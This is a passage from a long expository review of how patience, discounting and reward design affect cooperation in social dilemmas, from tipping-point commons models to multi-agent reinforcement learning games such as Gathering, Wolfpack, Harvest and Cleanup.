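| 50 years | 10,000 years | −5 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| 50 years | 10,000 years | −10 | 0.945 | 0.969 |
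| 50 years | 100 years | −5 | 0.979 | Never |
| 50 years | 10 years | −5 | Never | Never |
| 5 years | 10,000 years | −5 | 0.667 | 0.903 |

The conditions for a comedy are demanding. A discount factor of 0.995 means that actors value next year only about half a per cent less than this one. If m is milder than about −4, even perfect patience doesn't produce a comedy. A ten-year collapse leaves the tragedy in place at any discount factor, because deterring a defector would take 32 years of damage.

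In a large group, collapse has to be much worse to deter anyone from defecting, because the chance of collapse depends on the share of actors who defect. Among 200 actors, a single defector would add only 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* finds that as the group grows, the critical severity approaches a fixed amount per actor, however productive the public good is. Productivity stops mattering because a contributor in a large group gets back almost none of its own contribution.

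According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the severity of the collapse ultimately determines whether the actors do anything, so polarized beliefs about climate change threaten global agreements. The model makes this plausible, because a country that expects a mild collapse can be in the tragedy region while an equally patient neighbour that expects a severe one is not.

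These thresholds assume actors who can work out the consequences of each policy, but learning agents can show a similar shift. *Collective cooperative intelligence* reports a simulation with the same kind of collapse, in which learning agents defected fully at discount factors below 0.7 and shifted to full cooperation at higher ones.

### Patience can also create the dilemma

Barfuss's two actors face a Prisoner's Dilemma even within a single year. Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024) removed this one-year dilemma in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, so that the actors affect one another only through the environment. In *Ex*, an exercise on this model, each actor either conserves the resource or exploits it more intensively, and its immediate benefit doesn't depend on what the other does. But each actor who exploits raises the chance of a collapse that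 hurts both.

Set the benefit of exploiting at 1, of conserving at 0.5 and of a collapsed environment at 0. Suppose that the environment collapses with probability 0.2 per round if one actor exploits it and 0.4 if both do, and that it takes ten rounds on average to recover. The same kind of calculation then gives these ranges:

| Discount factor | Incentives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | Both prefer joint exploitation to joint conservation |
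| 0.34 to 0.81 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.81 to 0.91 | Coordination game |
| Above 0.91 | Conserving pays whatever the other does |

Very impatient actors face no dilemma, because running the resource down is the right choice by their own standards. Two somewhat more patient actors would both prefer joint conservation, but each still gains by exploiting. Making impatient actors slightly more patient can therefore leave their behaviour unchanged but make them regret the outcome.

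### Patient crews that still overfish

Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980) shows that patience may fail to prevent overuse even if it always has an effect. In their model, two countries fish the same stock, and each chooses how much to catch every season rather than choosing between two actions. The remaining stock grows before the next season. Each country's benefit is the logarithm of its catch, so an extra fish adds less benefit when the catch is already large.

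Suppose that an unfished stock would settle at 1, and that a stock of y left in the water grows to √y by the next season. If the countries maximized their joint benefit, they would leave a fraction γ/2 of the stock each season. In equilibrium they leave only

$$\frac{\gamma}{4-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.5, the two countries leave 14 per cent of the fish when they should leave 25 per cent. With γ = 0.9, they leave 29 per cent when they should leave 45 per cent, and as γ approaches 1, they leave a third when they should leave half. More patience makes both countries catch less, but they still leave too few fish. The shortfall grows with the number of countries, and ten almost perfectly patient countries would leave one fish in eleven.

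A country that spares a fish bears the whole loss this season, but its rival will take a share of the larger stock that results. Patience makes next season's fish more valuable to a country without changing who gets them. The stock also shrinks smoothly, with no sudden collapse to deter either country, so each can always catch slightly more at only a slight loss to itself.

The countries here use Markov strategies, so they respond only to the size of the stock. If they could respond to each other's past catches, patient countries might sustain a better outcome through retaliation. Economists still often assume Markov strategies. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), for example, uses them in a climate game with a tipping point because they ensure that no region will later want to abandon its plan.

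### Seeing ahead and caring about what is there

Patience is of little use to players who can't tell what is coming. Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments*, separated the two by letting people who look ahead compete with people who do not. Everyone chooses between a low-impact and a high-impact way of using a resource. Myopic people switch towards whichever pays more now. Forecasters also see how fast the environment is changing, assume that it will continue at that rate and discount the payoffs they expect. They perceive the advantage of low impact as

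$$(\pi_L-\pi_H) + \frac{\dot n}{\rho}\,\frac{\partial(\pi_L-\pi_H)}{\partial n}$$

where the π's are the current payoffs, n is the state of the environment, ṅ is its rate of change and ρ is the discount rate, which is lower for more patient people. Suppose low impact pays 0.2 less today, but environmental change is improving its relative payoff by 0.05 a year. With a discount rate of 0.1, a forecaster adds 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and switches to low impact at once. With a discount rate of 1, the forecaster adds only 0.05 and stays with high impact.

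Forecasters give up some payoff to make forecasts, and they compete with myopic people on present payoffs alone. They can still spread in a fluctuating environment because they switch to the better strategy earlier. But as they spread, they damp the fluctuations, and in a steady environment the benefit of forecasting is smaller than the payoff given up. The population therefore settles into a stable mixture of forecasters and myopic people. Both types earn more on average than they would without forecasters, so forecasters provide a public good while acting in their own interest.

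This kind of foresight smooths out booms and busts, but it doesn't necessarily stop overuse. Once the environment stops changing, ṅ is 0 and forecasters judge the two strategies the same way myopic people do, so a resting point at which people overuse the resource remains one however far ahead they look. Forecasters anticipate the whole population's effect on the environment but don't consider their own small effect on it.

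Adamson and Hilker (2020) have argued that too much concern for the distant future can backfire. This might happen under Tilman and colleagues' formula. If the environment is deteriorating by 0.01 a year and the discount rate is 0.001, the average forecast is 10 units below the present state, on a scale from 0 to 1. A very patient forecaster would react very strongly to a small and perhaps temporary change. In Barfuss's two-actor game, by contrast, the actors know the true probabilities, and greed doesn't return as they become more patient. Whether extreme patience does harm therefore depends partly on how quickly forecasts lose their accuracy.

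Expecting to live through a collapse deters defection, but the risk of not surviving can encourage it, because people have reason to discount benefits they may not live to enjoy. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. In Barfuss's game with m = −5, a discount factor of 0.999 makes cooperation dominant. An unrelated 1 per cent yearly chance that the game ends for good lowers the effective discount factor to about 0.989, at which cooperation is the better choice only if the other actor cooperates too.

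### When the danger responds to behaviour

Cooperation can also persist among people who don't plan ahead, if their current payoffs already reflect the risk of collective loss. In a collective-risk game, a group must reach a target number of contributors, or its members risk losing what they kept. *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2023) models a version in which this risk rises when many people defect and falls when many contribute. People in the model move towards whichever strategy currently has the higher payoff.

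Suppose groups of six need four contributors to meet a target, and each contributor gives up a tenth of what they start with. Let u be the speed at which defectors raise the risk relative to the speed at which contributors lower it. In Liu and colleagues' equations, a stable mixture of contributors and defectors requires u above 1.5. With u = 2, two-thirds of the population can go on contributing, while groups that miss the target face a risk of about 30 per cent. At exactly 1.5, cooperation and risk can rise and fall endlessly. Below 1.5, the risk builds up too slowly to bring contributors back in time, so the mixture is unstable, and contributions disappear in the examples that Liu and colleagues show.

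Even with a fast response, universal defection at maximum risk is also stable, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. Later models keep this feature or add further feedback. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* assumes that more cooperation lowers the cost of cooperating as well as the risk. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, add people who pay extra for protection that covers everyone, such as a network for detecting epidemics. The protection works only if enough people pay for it.

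For some parameter values, Li and colleagues find three stable outcomes: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture of defectors and protectors. More effective protection can make the mixture possible, but it doesn't help the first few protectors in a population of defectors. Too few of them meet in one group to activate the protection, so they give up some of their payoff and get nothing in return. A better technology for averting disaster may therefore fail because too few people use it at first. More patience wouldn't fix this in the model, because its players don't discount future payoffs.

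### When patience is necessary and when it is enough

Cooperation requires patience when only a later loss deters defection, but not when the danger is immediate. In Barfuss's game with m = −5, even actors who ignore the future would cooperate with a cooperator if being the only defector brought at least a 25 per cent chance of collapse in the same year.

Patience can be sufficient for cooperation only if each player's own defection noticeably raises the chance of damage, and the damage is severe, lasts long and falls on the defector. Even then, patience may only turn the dilemma into a coordination game, in which players who distrust each other still defect. Cooperation becomes the only sensible choice under a much narrower range of conditions, which large groups will find hard to meet without retaliation, agreements or some other help.

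In the fish war, patience reduces overuse but can't end it. Patience doesn't help when defection brings a lasting advantage, as in Hilbe and colleagues' three-state game, and learning agents sometimes defect more as they become more patient. Giving an AI agent a longer horizon therefore favours cooperation only if the later consequences of defection are bad for the agent, or if its designers have made it care about the people those consequences harm.

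## Simulations: two games with one payoff matrix that respond differently

In the paper that defined sequential social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues found evidence that learning agents can defect more as they become more patient. They trained pairs of agents in two small video games, Gathering and Wolfpack. Under many settings both games reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet giving the agents larger neural networks made them less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

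### The two games

Both games take place on a grid, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. At each step an agent can move one square in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. It sees only the part of the grid around and in front of it.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each. An apple grows back a fixed number of steps after a player picks it. Players can tag a rival by hitting them twice with a beam, which removes the rival from the game for a fixed number of steps. The only reason to tag a rival is to have the apples to oneself until the rival returns. The researchers measured defection by how often an agent fired the beam while both players were in the game.

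In Wolfpack, the two players are wolves chasing a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward, which is larger for a joint capture than for a lone one. In the game's story, this is because two wolves can defend a carcass from scavengers better than one. Defection is measured as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so it is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they always hunt alone.

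### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that looks at the agent's current view and estimates how much discounted reward each of the eight actions will eventually bring. Suppose an agent with view $o$ takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and then has the new view $o'$. Training moves the estimate $Q(o,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a')$$

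which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The discount factor γ was 0.99 by default. Agents chose the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random moves that fell from 100 to 10 per cent during training. They also kept a store of recent experience, 100,000 steps by default, and trained on random samples from it.

Each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of the environment, without reasoning about what the other was learning. Du and colleagues point out that this makes learning harder, because the environment seems to change whenever the other agent improves. The networks also had no memory of earlier views, so an agent could not retaliate for a shot fired a hundred steps earlier, which largely rules out strategies like tit-for-tat.

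After 40 million steps of training, agents in Gathering fired often when apples were scarce and tagged players were removed for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful or tagging removed a rival only briefly. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures and a larger capture radius led to more joint hunting. Some wolves met first and then went after the prey together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

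### From trained agents to a payoff matrix

To find out what kind of dilemma each game was, Leibo and colleagues estimated a two-by-two table in four steps:

1. Train many agents under different conditions, such as scarce or plentiful apples.
2. Sort them into cooperators and defectors. Instead of applying thresholds to a measure such as the firing rate, the researchers took the agents from the most peaceful training conditions as cooperators and those from the most aggressive conditions as defectors.
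3. Choose the version of the game to classify, draw agents from the two groups and let them play an episode. Enter their rewards in the matching cell of the table: both cooperate, both defect, or one of each.
4. Repeat with new draws until the averages settle.

The researchers calculated greed and fear from these averages. Most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed arose because a player who removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Fear arose because two aggressive players take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts, and Chicken, depending on the bonus and the radius.

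### Patience, experience and network size

The researchers then left the rules alone and changed the agents.

| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

Patience probably increased defection in Gathering because tagging means giving up some apples now to get more later. Suppose, as an invented example, that aiming takes five steps in which the agent would otherwise have collected 0.1 apples per step, and that the rival's absence then brings an extra 0.05 apples per step for 25 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gives up 0.49 discounted apples and gains 1.06, so tagging is worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives up 0.41 and gains only 0.27. The apples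 grow back at the same rate whatever the players do, so aggression causes no later damage that a patient agent would want to avoid. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, because one player couldn't pick them all.

Leibo and colleagues don't explain the same effect in Wolfpack. It is harder to understand there, because one might expect patient wolves to be more willing to wait for a partner.

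Patience increases cooperation in games where defectors risk losing future help, unlike in Gathering, where they gain future apples. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), Q-learning agents with reputations cooperated much more at higher discount factors. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) found the same for most of the language models it tested in a donation game with gossip.

The larger store of experience gave agents more practice with one another's behaviour. In Gathering, this helped them more with dodging the beam than with aiming it. In Wolfpack, it gave them more chances to learn to hunt together.

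The effect of network size depended on which behaviour was harder to learn. In the apple-picking game, a peaceful player can mostly ignore the other player, but an attacker has to track and hit a moving target, which larger networks were better at learning. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A more capable agent may therefore cooperate more or less, depending on whether cooperation or defection is harder to learn in its environment.

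### How much rests on one comparison

Leibo and colleagues conclude that matrix games can't capture this difference, because Gathering and Wolfpack look alike as matrices but respond in opposite ways to a change in the agents' network size. Their other two changes to the agents had the same effect in both games, so the argument depends on network size, and they compared only two sizes.

The matrices were also not identical. Many different payoff tables count as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their exact numbers matter. For example, if the temptation payoff in the table of 3, 0, 4 and 1 rises from 4 to 5, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the discount factor that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Two games of the same type could therefore respond differently to some changes because their payoffs differ, which a matrix does capture. A cleaner test would use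 two games with the same four payoffs that differ only in which behaviour is harder to learn.

Network size can also affect cooperation when cooperating takes no skill. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. The payoffs never changed, and cooperating was a single move. All the agents shared one deep Q-network, which took as input the last moves of an agent and its neighbours. When the agents explored little, they cooperated more if the network or their store of experience was larger. When they explored a lot, cooperation was low at every network size.

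This weakens the inference from network size to learning difficulty, since larger networks may have been better at responding to what the neighbours did. But it doesn't explain why the effect of network size reversed between Gathering and Wolfpack. The difference in difficulty is still the most plausible explanation for the reversal, although Leibo and colleagues didn't measure difficulty separately from the behaviour they used it to explain.

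### Cooperation that is hard to learn

The best evidence that difficulty alone can prevent cooperation comes from a later experiment with a different learning algorithm. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid with two agents, a stag and two plants. If the agents reach the stag together, each gets 25. An agent that reaches it alone gets −1, and an agent that reaches a plant gets 2. Both agents can see the whole grid, and the episode ends when each has received a reward.

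The researchers made eight versions of the game, varying whether the agents started in fixed corners or at random, whether the stag started in the centre or at random, and whether it moved towards the nearest agent or at random. They trained separate agents five times in each version, using proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they settled almost entirely on plants and earned a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50.

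Yasir and colleagues then checked whether hunting was possible in those three versions. They first trained agents with no reward for plants and a small penalty for every step, so that hunting was the only way to earn anything. When they restored the original rules, the agents continued to hunt often enough to earn far more than before. Cooperation was therefore feasible and reasonably stable, but agents that started from scratch didn't find it, even with longer training or a search over settings that included discount factors from 0.98 to 0.999.

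With both kinds of agent, the researchers could estimate payoff matrices as Leibo and colleagues had done. In the three difficult versions, two hunters earned between 8 and 15 each, two foragers about 2 each, and a hunter paired with a forager about 0.5 or less. A player who had to choose once between these ready-made policies should hunt if there is at least a 10 to 20 per cent chance, depending on the version, that the partner will hunt too. Yasir and colleagues call foraging the risk-dominant choice, but by the usual definition hunting is risk-dominant, because it has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to hunt or forage. Someone who had only the matrix would expect cooperation to be fairly easy.

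To separate the effect of difficulty from that of conflicting interests, the researchers trained a single policy to control both agents and maximize their combined reward. The combined reward removed both the risk of being exploited and the incentive to exploit, but the policy still performed about as badly as the separate agents in the same three versions. An agent that wanders onto the randomly moving stag alone gets −1, while plants stay still and give a reliable reward, so agents may well learn to avoid the stag before they learn to reach it together.

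Yasir and colleagues estimated matrices only for the three versions in which agents failed. They didn't show that an easy version and a difficult one have the same payoffs, so the study doesn't quite provide the cleaner test described above. They did show that agents can end up defecting even when the incentives favour cooperation. A fine on defectors or a guarantee for lone cooperators might not fix this, because the agents may still never discover how to cooperate.

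A better learning algorithm doesn't solve the incentive problem either. According to *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), letting agents train against one another isn't enough to make them able to solve social dilemmas. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found much the same with proximal policy optimization in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine games. In their version of Cleanup, agents that learned only from their own rewards earned almost nothing, while agents that shared their rewards earned about 970 in total.

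### What a matrix over policies keeps and loses

An empirical payoff matrix describes the choice between finished policies. It fits the case of a company choosing which of two trained trading programs to use against a competitor facing the same choice, for example. The matrix includes all the delayed effects within an episode, so it shows whether switching to the defecting program would increase the company's payoff.

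The matrix doesn't show how likely an agent is to learn either policy. It also combines different ways of cooperating into one cell, although waiting beside the prey takes different skills from looking for the other wolf before hunting. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) covers players in unequal positions by giving each its own R, S, T and P and requiring both to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

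The measured payoffs also depend on how the cooperators and defectors are chosen. An agent trained among plentiful apples may do badly when apples are scarce, partly because it is peaceful and partly because it has never had to search for food. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by training both types in the same version of Gathering. The defectors maximized their own rewards, while the cooperators also gave some weight to the other player's. The researchers then mixed the two policies in varying proportions. Whatever the partner did, an agent earned more by being less cooperative, but total rewards were higher when both were more cooperative. The Prisoner's Dilemma in Gathering therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular threshold, at least among mixtures of these two policies.

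Guo and colleagues also sorted agents by training reward, but used Schelling diagrams instead of two-by-two tables. Their suite contains neither Gathering nor Wolfpack, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison of network sizes. Some games in the suite were different dilemmas from the ones their designs suggest. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or two to four agents can mine gold together for 8 each. This looks like a Stag Hunt, where the only incentive to defect is fear. With trained agents, however, the incentive was mainly greed, because cooperators concentrated on gold and left more iron for a defector.

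In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours, one colour for each player. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Under these rules, a player with a considerate partner should gain by taking every coin in reach. Guo and colleagues nevertheless found fear but not greed: agents did better by cooperating if their partner cooperated. This may be because their selfish agents collected coins less efficiently. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) found both fear and greed in its version, so the type of dilemma researchers measure can depend on how they built the game and trained the agents, even when the basic rules are the same.

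## Simulations: training methods that produce cooperation over many steps

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a tit-for-tat player only has to copy the other player's last move. This doesn't carry over to Harvest and Cleanup, the two orchard games described earlier, because the same action can belong to a cooperative policy or a defecting one. Picking an apple does no harm when the orchard is full, but it can ruin a patch with one apple left. Players see only the squares around them, so they may miss what others do, and the damage may appear hundreds of steps after the act that caused it. In a group of five, a player who retaliates against another by overharvesting also hurts the three who didn't overharvest.

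Retaliation also requires memory, which the agents in Gathering and Wolfpack lacked. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that mutual defection is still an equilibrium even with memory, and agents that train against each other may end up there.

Researchers have tried to overcome these problems by changing the agents' rewards, by having agents reciprocate with whole policies, and by making each agent account for how it affects its partner's learning.

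### The two games and how to score them

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied an earlier version of Harvest. An empty square has a 10 per cent chance per step of growing a new apple if more than four apples are left nearby, a 1 per cent chance if only one or two are left, and no chance if none are. Players can fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps. In the later version by Hughes and colleagues, the beam instead takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the player who fires it.

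Harvest is a commons dilemma, where players cooperate by harvesting less, while Cleanup is a public-good dilemma, where they cooperate by cleaning up waste without being rewarded for it. The waste keeps building up, and the game starts with slightly too much of it for any apples to grow, so nobody gets any reward until somebody cleans.

A single agent's reward shows little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures. Here, $R^i$ is player i's total reward, N is the number of players and T is the number of steps.

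- *Efficiency* is the group's reward per step, $\sum_i R^i / T$.
- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: $1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}$.
- *Sustainability* is the average step at which players collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that harvests steadily scores about 500, and a group that strips the orchard in the first 200 steps scores 100 or so.
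- *Peace* is the average number of players who are not in a time-out.

If one of five players takes everything, the equality formula gives 0.2, not 0. Some later papers divide by N − 1 instead of N, which makes the minimum 0, so equality scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map, where it learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning algorithm could cope with delayed damage when the agent bore all of it. In groups, the agents moved clumsily for about the first 900 episodes and left plenty of apples. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the orchard halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level.

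The agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam rather than to harvest with restraint. The shooting left fewer agents harvesting at any time, which let the apples grow back. Efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell. When the researchers disabled the beam, the orchard did much worse. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam, and it drove the others out of a territory and harvested sustainably inside it. A high score for efficiency or sustainability therefore does not by itself show that agents are cooperating.

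### Penalties for being ahead or behind

The simplest change to the rewards is to give every agent the group's total. Hughes and colleagues call this ineffective because an agent may be rewarded for others' work and so learn to do nothing. But in Guo and colleagues' Cleanup results, agents with shared rewards did far better than selfish ones, which suggests that this problem isn't always serious. A more lasting objection is that a selfish agent that joins such a group can benefit from the others' work without contributing.

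Hughes and colleagues instead adapted a model of human preferences that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for one-stage games. An agent with *inequity aversion* loses reward when its earnings differ from those of others. In a game with many steps, players collect apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would be meaningless. The agents therefore compare running totals in which older rewards fade:

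$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here $r_i^t$ is player i's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that sets how fast old rewards fade. The agent then learns from the adjusted reward

$$\hat r_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_j^t-e_i^t,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_i^t-e_j^t,0)$$

The α term penalizes an agent for getting less reward than others, and the β term penalizes it for getting more. Hughes and colleagues liken the two to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

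Suppose one of five players has a running total of 16 and the other four have 6 each. With those values, the leader loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per step if it is averse to being ahead. Each of the others loses (5/4) × 10 = 12.5 per step if it is averse to being behind. A player averse to being behind therefore has a strong reason to fine the leader, since the fine takes 1 off its own total and 50 off the leader's.

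These penalties bring a delayed harm forward in time. In Harvest, overpicking brings an immediate reward and the shortage comes much later, so a learning agent has trouble connecting the two. But an agent that overpicks also pulls ahead of the others at once, and the penalty or fine arrives while it is still overpicking. Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the inequity penalties, and the benefit disappeared. The penalties had helped by adding an immediate reward signal that stood in for the later damage, with no change to the agents' discount factor.

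The two kinds of aversion helped in different games. In Cleanup, five agents averse to being ahead reached a high total reward, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. Cleaning reduces such an agent's penalty because it produces apples for others. Aversion to being behind didn't help there, since fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, aversion to being ahead brought only a small improvement, while a single agent averse to being behind could make the group's harvest sustainable by fining overpickers. The fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

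Whether cooperation survives a selfish newcomer depends on which aversion produced it. The lone punisher in Harvest played with four ordinary selfish learners, so its method clearly works against them, provided that the game lets players punish and they can see one another's earnings. Agents averse to being ahead are easy to exploit, and Hughes and colleagues needed a whole group of them to get cooperation. A short-run calculation in their appendix suggests why. Suppose that cooperators earn c, defectors earn d, and x of the N players in a large group cooperate. A defector is then (d − c)x/N above the group's average. If its penalty is g times that lead, cooperating pays more only when

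$$g\cdot\frac{x}{N} > 1$$

With g = 2, at least half the group must already be cooperating before the penalty can keep anyone from defecting.

### Players who are not alike

Inequity aversion treats a difference in earnings as a sign that somebody is defecting. That inference fails when some agents can earn more than others without defecting. *Fairness over Equality* tested inequity aversion in a version of Harvest where five agents got 1.5 for each apple and five got 0.5. The low earners fell behind whatever they did, and the penalties for falling behind were so large that they stopped moving. The high earners took the remaining apples. Under a related method that rewards agents for keeping their earnings close to the group's average, low earners shot high earners more often than they shot one another, because that narrowed the gap.

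The paper's remedy is to measure each agent against its own record. It replaces the running total with a score that shows where the total lies within the agent's own range:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total now} - \text{lowest total so far}}{\text{highest total so far} - \text{lowest total so far}}$$

An agent at its personal best scores 1, whether an apple is worth 1.5 or 0.5 to it. The designers can also weight the penalty more heavily for agents whose actions affect others more. Agents no longer need to see everyone's earnings, because they exchange estimates with the agents they can see.

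With these changes, both types of agent cooperated actively in Harvest. In a version of Coins with unequal rewards, both learned to collect only their own coins. However, an agent's best total so far may come from luck or from exploiting others, and the adjustment formula can't distinguish these from honest success. The designers also set the penalty weights by hand, so they have to know in advance which agents matter most.

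### Caring about others' future rewards

Inequity aversion compares what players have already earned. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used future rewards instead and combined a dislike of inequality with direct concern for the other player. With two players, an agent maximizes

$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

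where the R's are each player's discounted rewards from now on (the formula treats losses separately). This α is the weight on the agent's own rewards. With ρ = 1 the agent cares only about the weighted sum, and lower values make it dislike unequal outcomes more.

In Cleanup, the researchers chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, an even split of 5 each is worth 5 to the agent. Getting 8 while the other gets 2 is worth only about 3.2, but getting 2 while the other gets 8 is worth about 5.5. These agents therefore put altruism ahead of equality.

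Wei and colleagues ran each method ten times in a two-player Cleanup where every attempt at cleaning had a 50 per cent chance of failing:

| Agents' reward | Runs in which both cleaned | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

When agents learned from their own reward or from the average reward, one did all the cleaning and the other ate. This division of labour produced far fewer apples than joint cleaning. In the ordinary version, where cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in six runs out of ten with the combined preferences and in three out of ten with inequity aversion.

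Agents with the combined preferences also did best in two-player Harvest, scoring 0.72 per step compared with 0.49 for selfish agents, but that comparison appears to rest on one training run per method. Wei and colleagues didn't pair their agents with selfish ones. An agent that puts 70 per cent of the weight on its partner's rewards would probably be easy to exploit, especially since these agents tended not to punish free-riders.

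### Tit-for-tat between whole policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich kept the idea of tit-for-tat but replaced its two moves with two trained policies. To get a defecting policy, they trained a pair of agents on their own rewards. To get a cooperative one, they trained a pair on the sum of both rewards. The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy and watches its partner. At each step it calculates a debit:

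$$D = Q_{\text{partner}}(s, a) - Q_{\text{partner}}(s, a^C)$$

Q is the partner's expected future reward if both players cooperate after this step, $a$ is what the partner did, and $a^C$ is what the cooperative policy would have done in its place. The debit is therefore the amount that the partner gained by deviating. The agent estimates it by simulating many copies of the game, half starting with each action. It then proceeds as follows:

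1. Add each step's debit to a running total.
2. While the total is below a threshold, keep cooperating.
3. Once the total passes the threshold, play the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. Clear the total and return to cooperation.

The method handles several difficulties that stop ordinary tit-for-tat from working. The agent judges each action by its expected effect, so it doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. It also counts delayed effects before the damage occurs.

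Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best by cooperating if, in every state, the loss from permanent mutual defection exceeds the largest possible debit divided by the discount factor. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, the largest debit is 4 − 3 = 1 and permanent mutual defection costs 2 per round, so the condition is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{\gamma}, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma > \frac13$$

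This is the threshold for grim trigger derived earlier. The proof extends the reasoning from repeated games to games with changing states, but it also requires that mutual defection be much worse than cooperation from every state the players might reach. This requirement can fail when the resource is already ruined, because mutual defection then leaves a partner only a little worse off.

They tested the agent in Coins, where a player who takes the other player's coin gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. They also included a grim-trigger agent that defected forever once its partner's action differed from the action given by the cooperative policy.

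| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Tit-for-tat between policies | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The grim-trigger agent did no better than a defector. Many paths to a coin are equally good, but the agent treated any path other than the one it would have chosen as defection. Judging actions by their value avoids this mistake.

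The researchers then tested whether a selfish agent could learn to exploit its partner in Coins. They fixed one player's strategy and trained a new agent from scratch on its own rewards. The new agent learned to take every coin when its partner always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent, and both players earned more. This is strong evidence that the tit-for-tat agent resists selfish learners, though it comes from only one game. In a version of the video game Pong, where scoring gives a player a reward of 1 and the opponent a reward of -2, the tit-for-tat agent again did well against fixed strategies, but the same training failed because the learning algorithm became unstable.

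The method requires a lot of the agent, which has to see what its partner does, know what its partner gains, and simulate the game at nearly every turn. Both players also need the same idea of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as maximizing the sum of rewards. This definition is natural when the players are interchangeable, but open to dispute when one of them is poorer or has to do all the work.

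### Judging a partner by results

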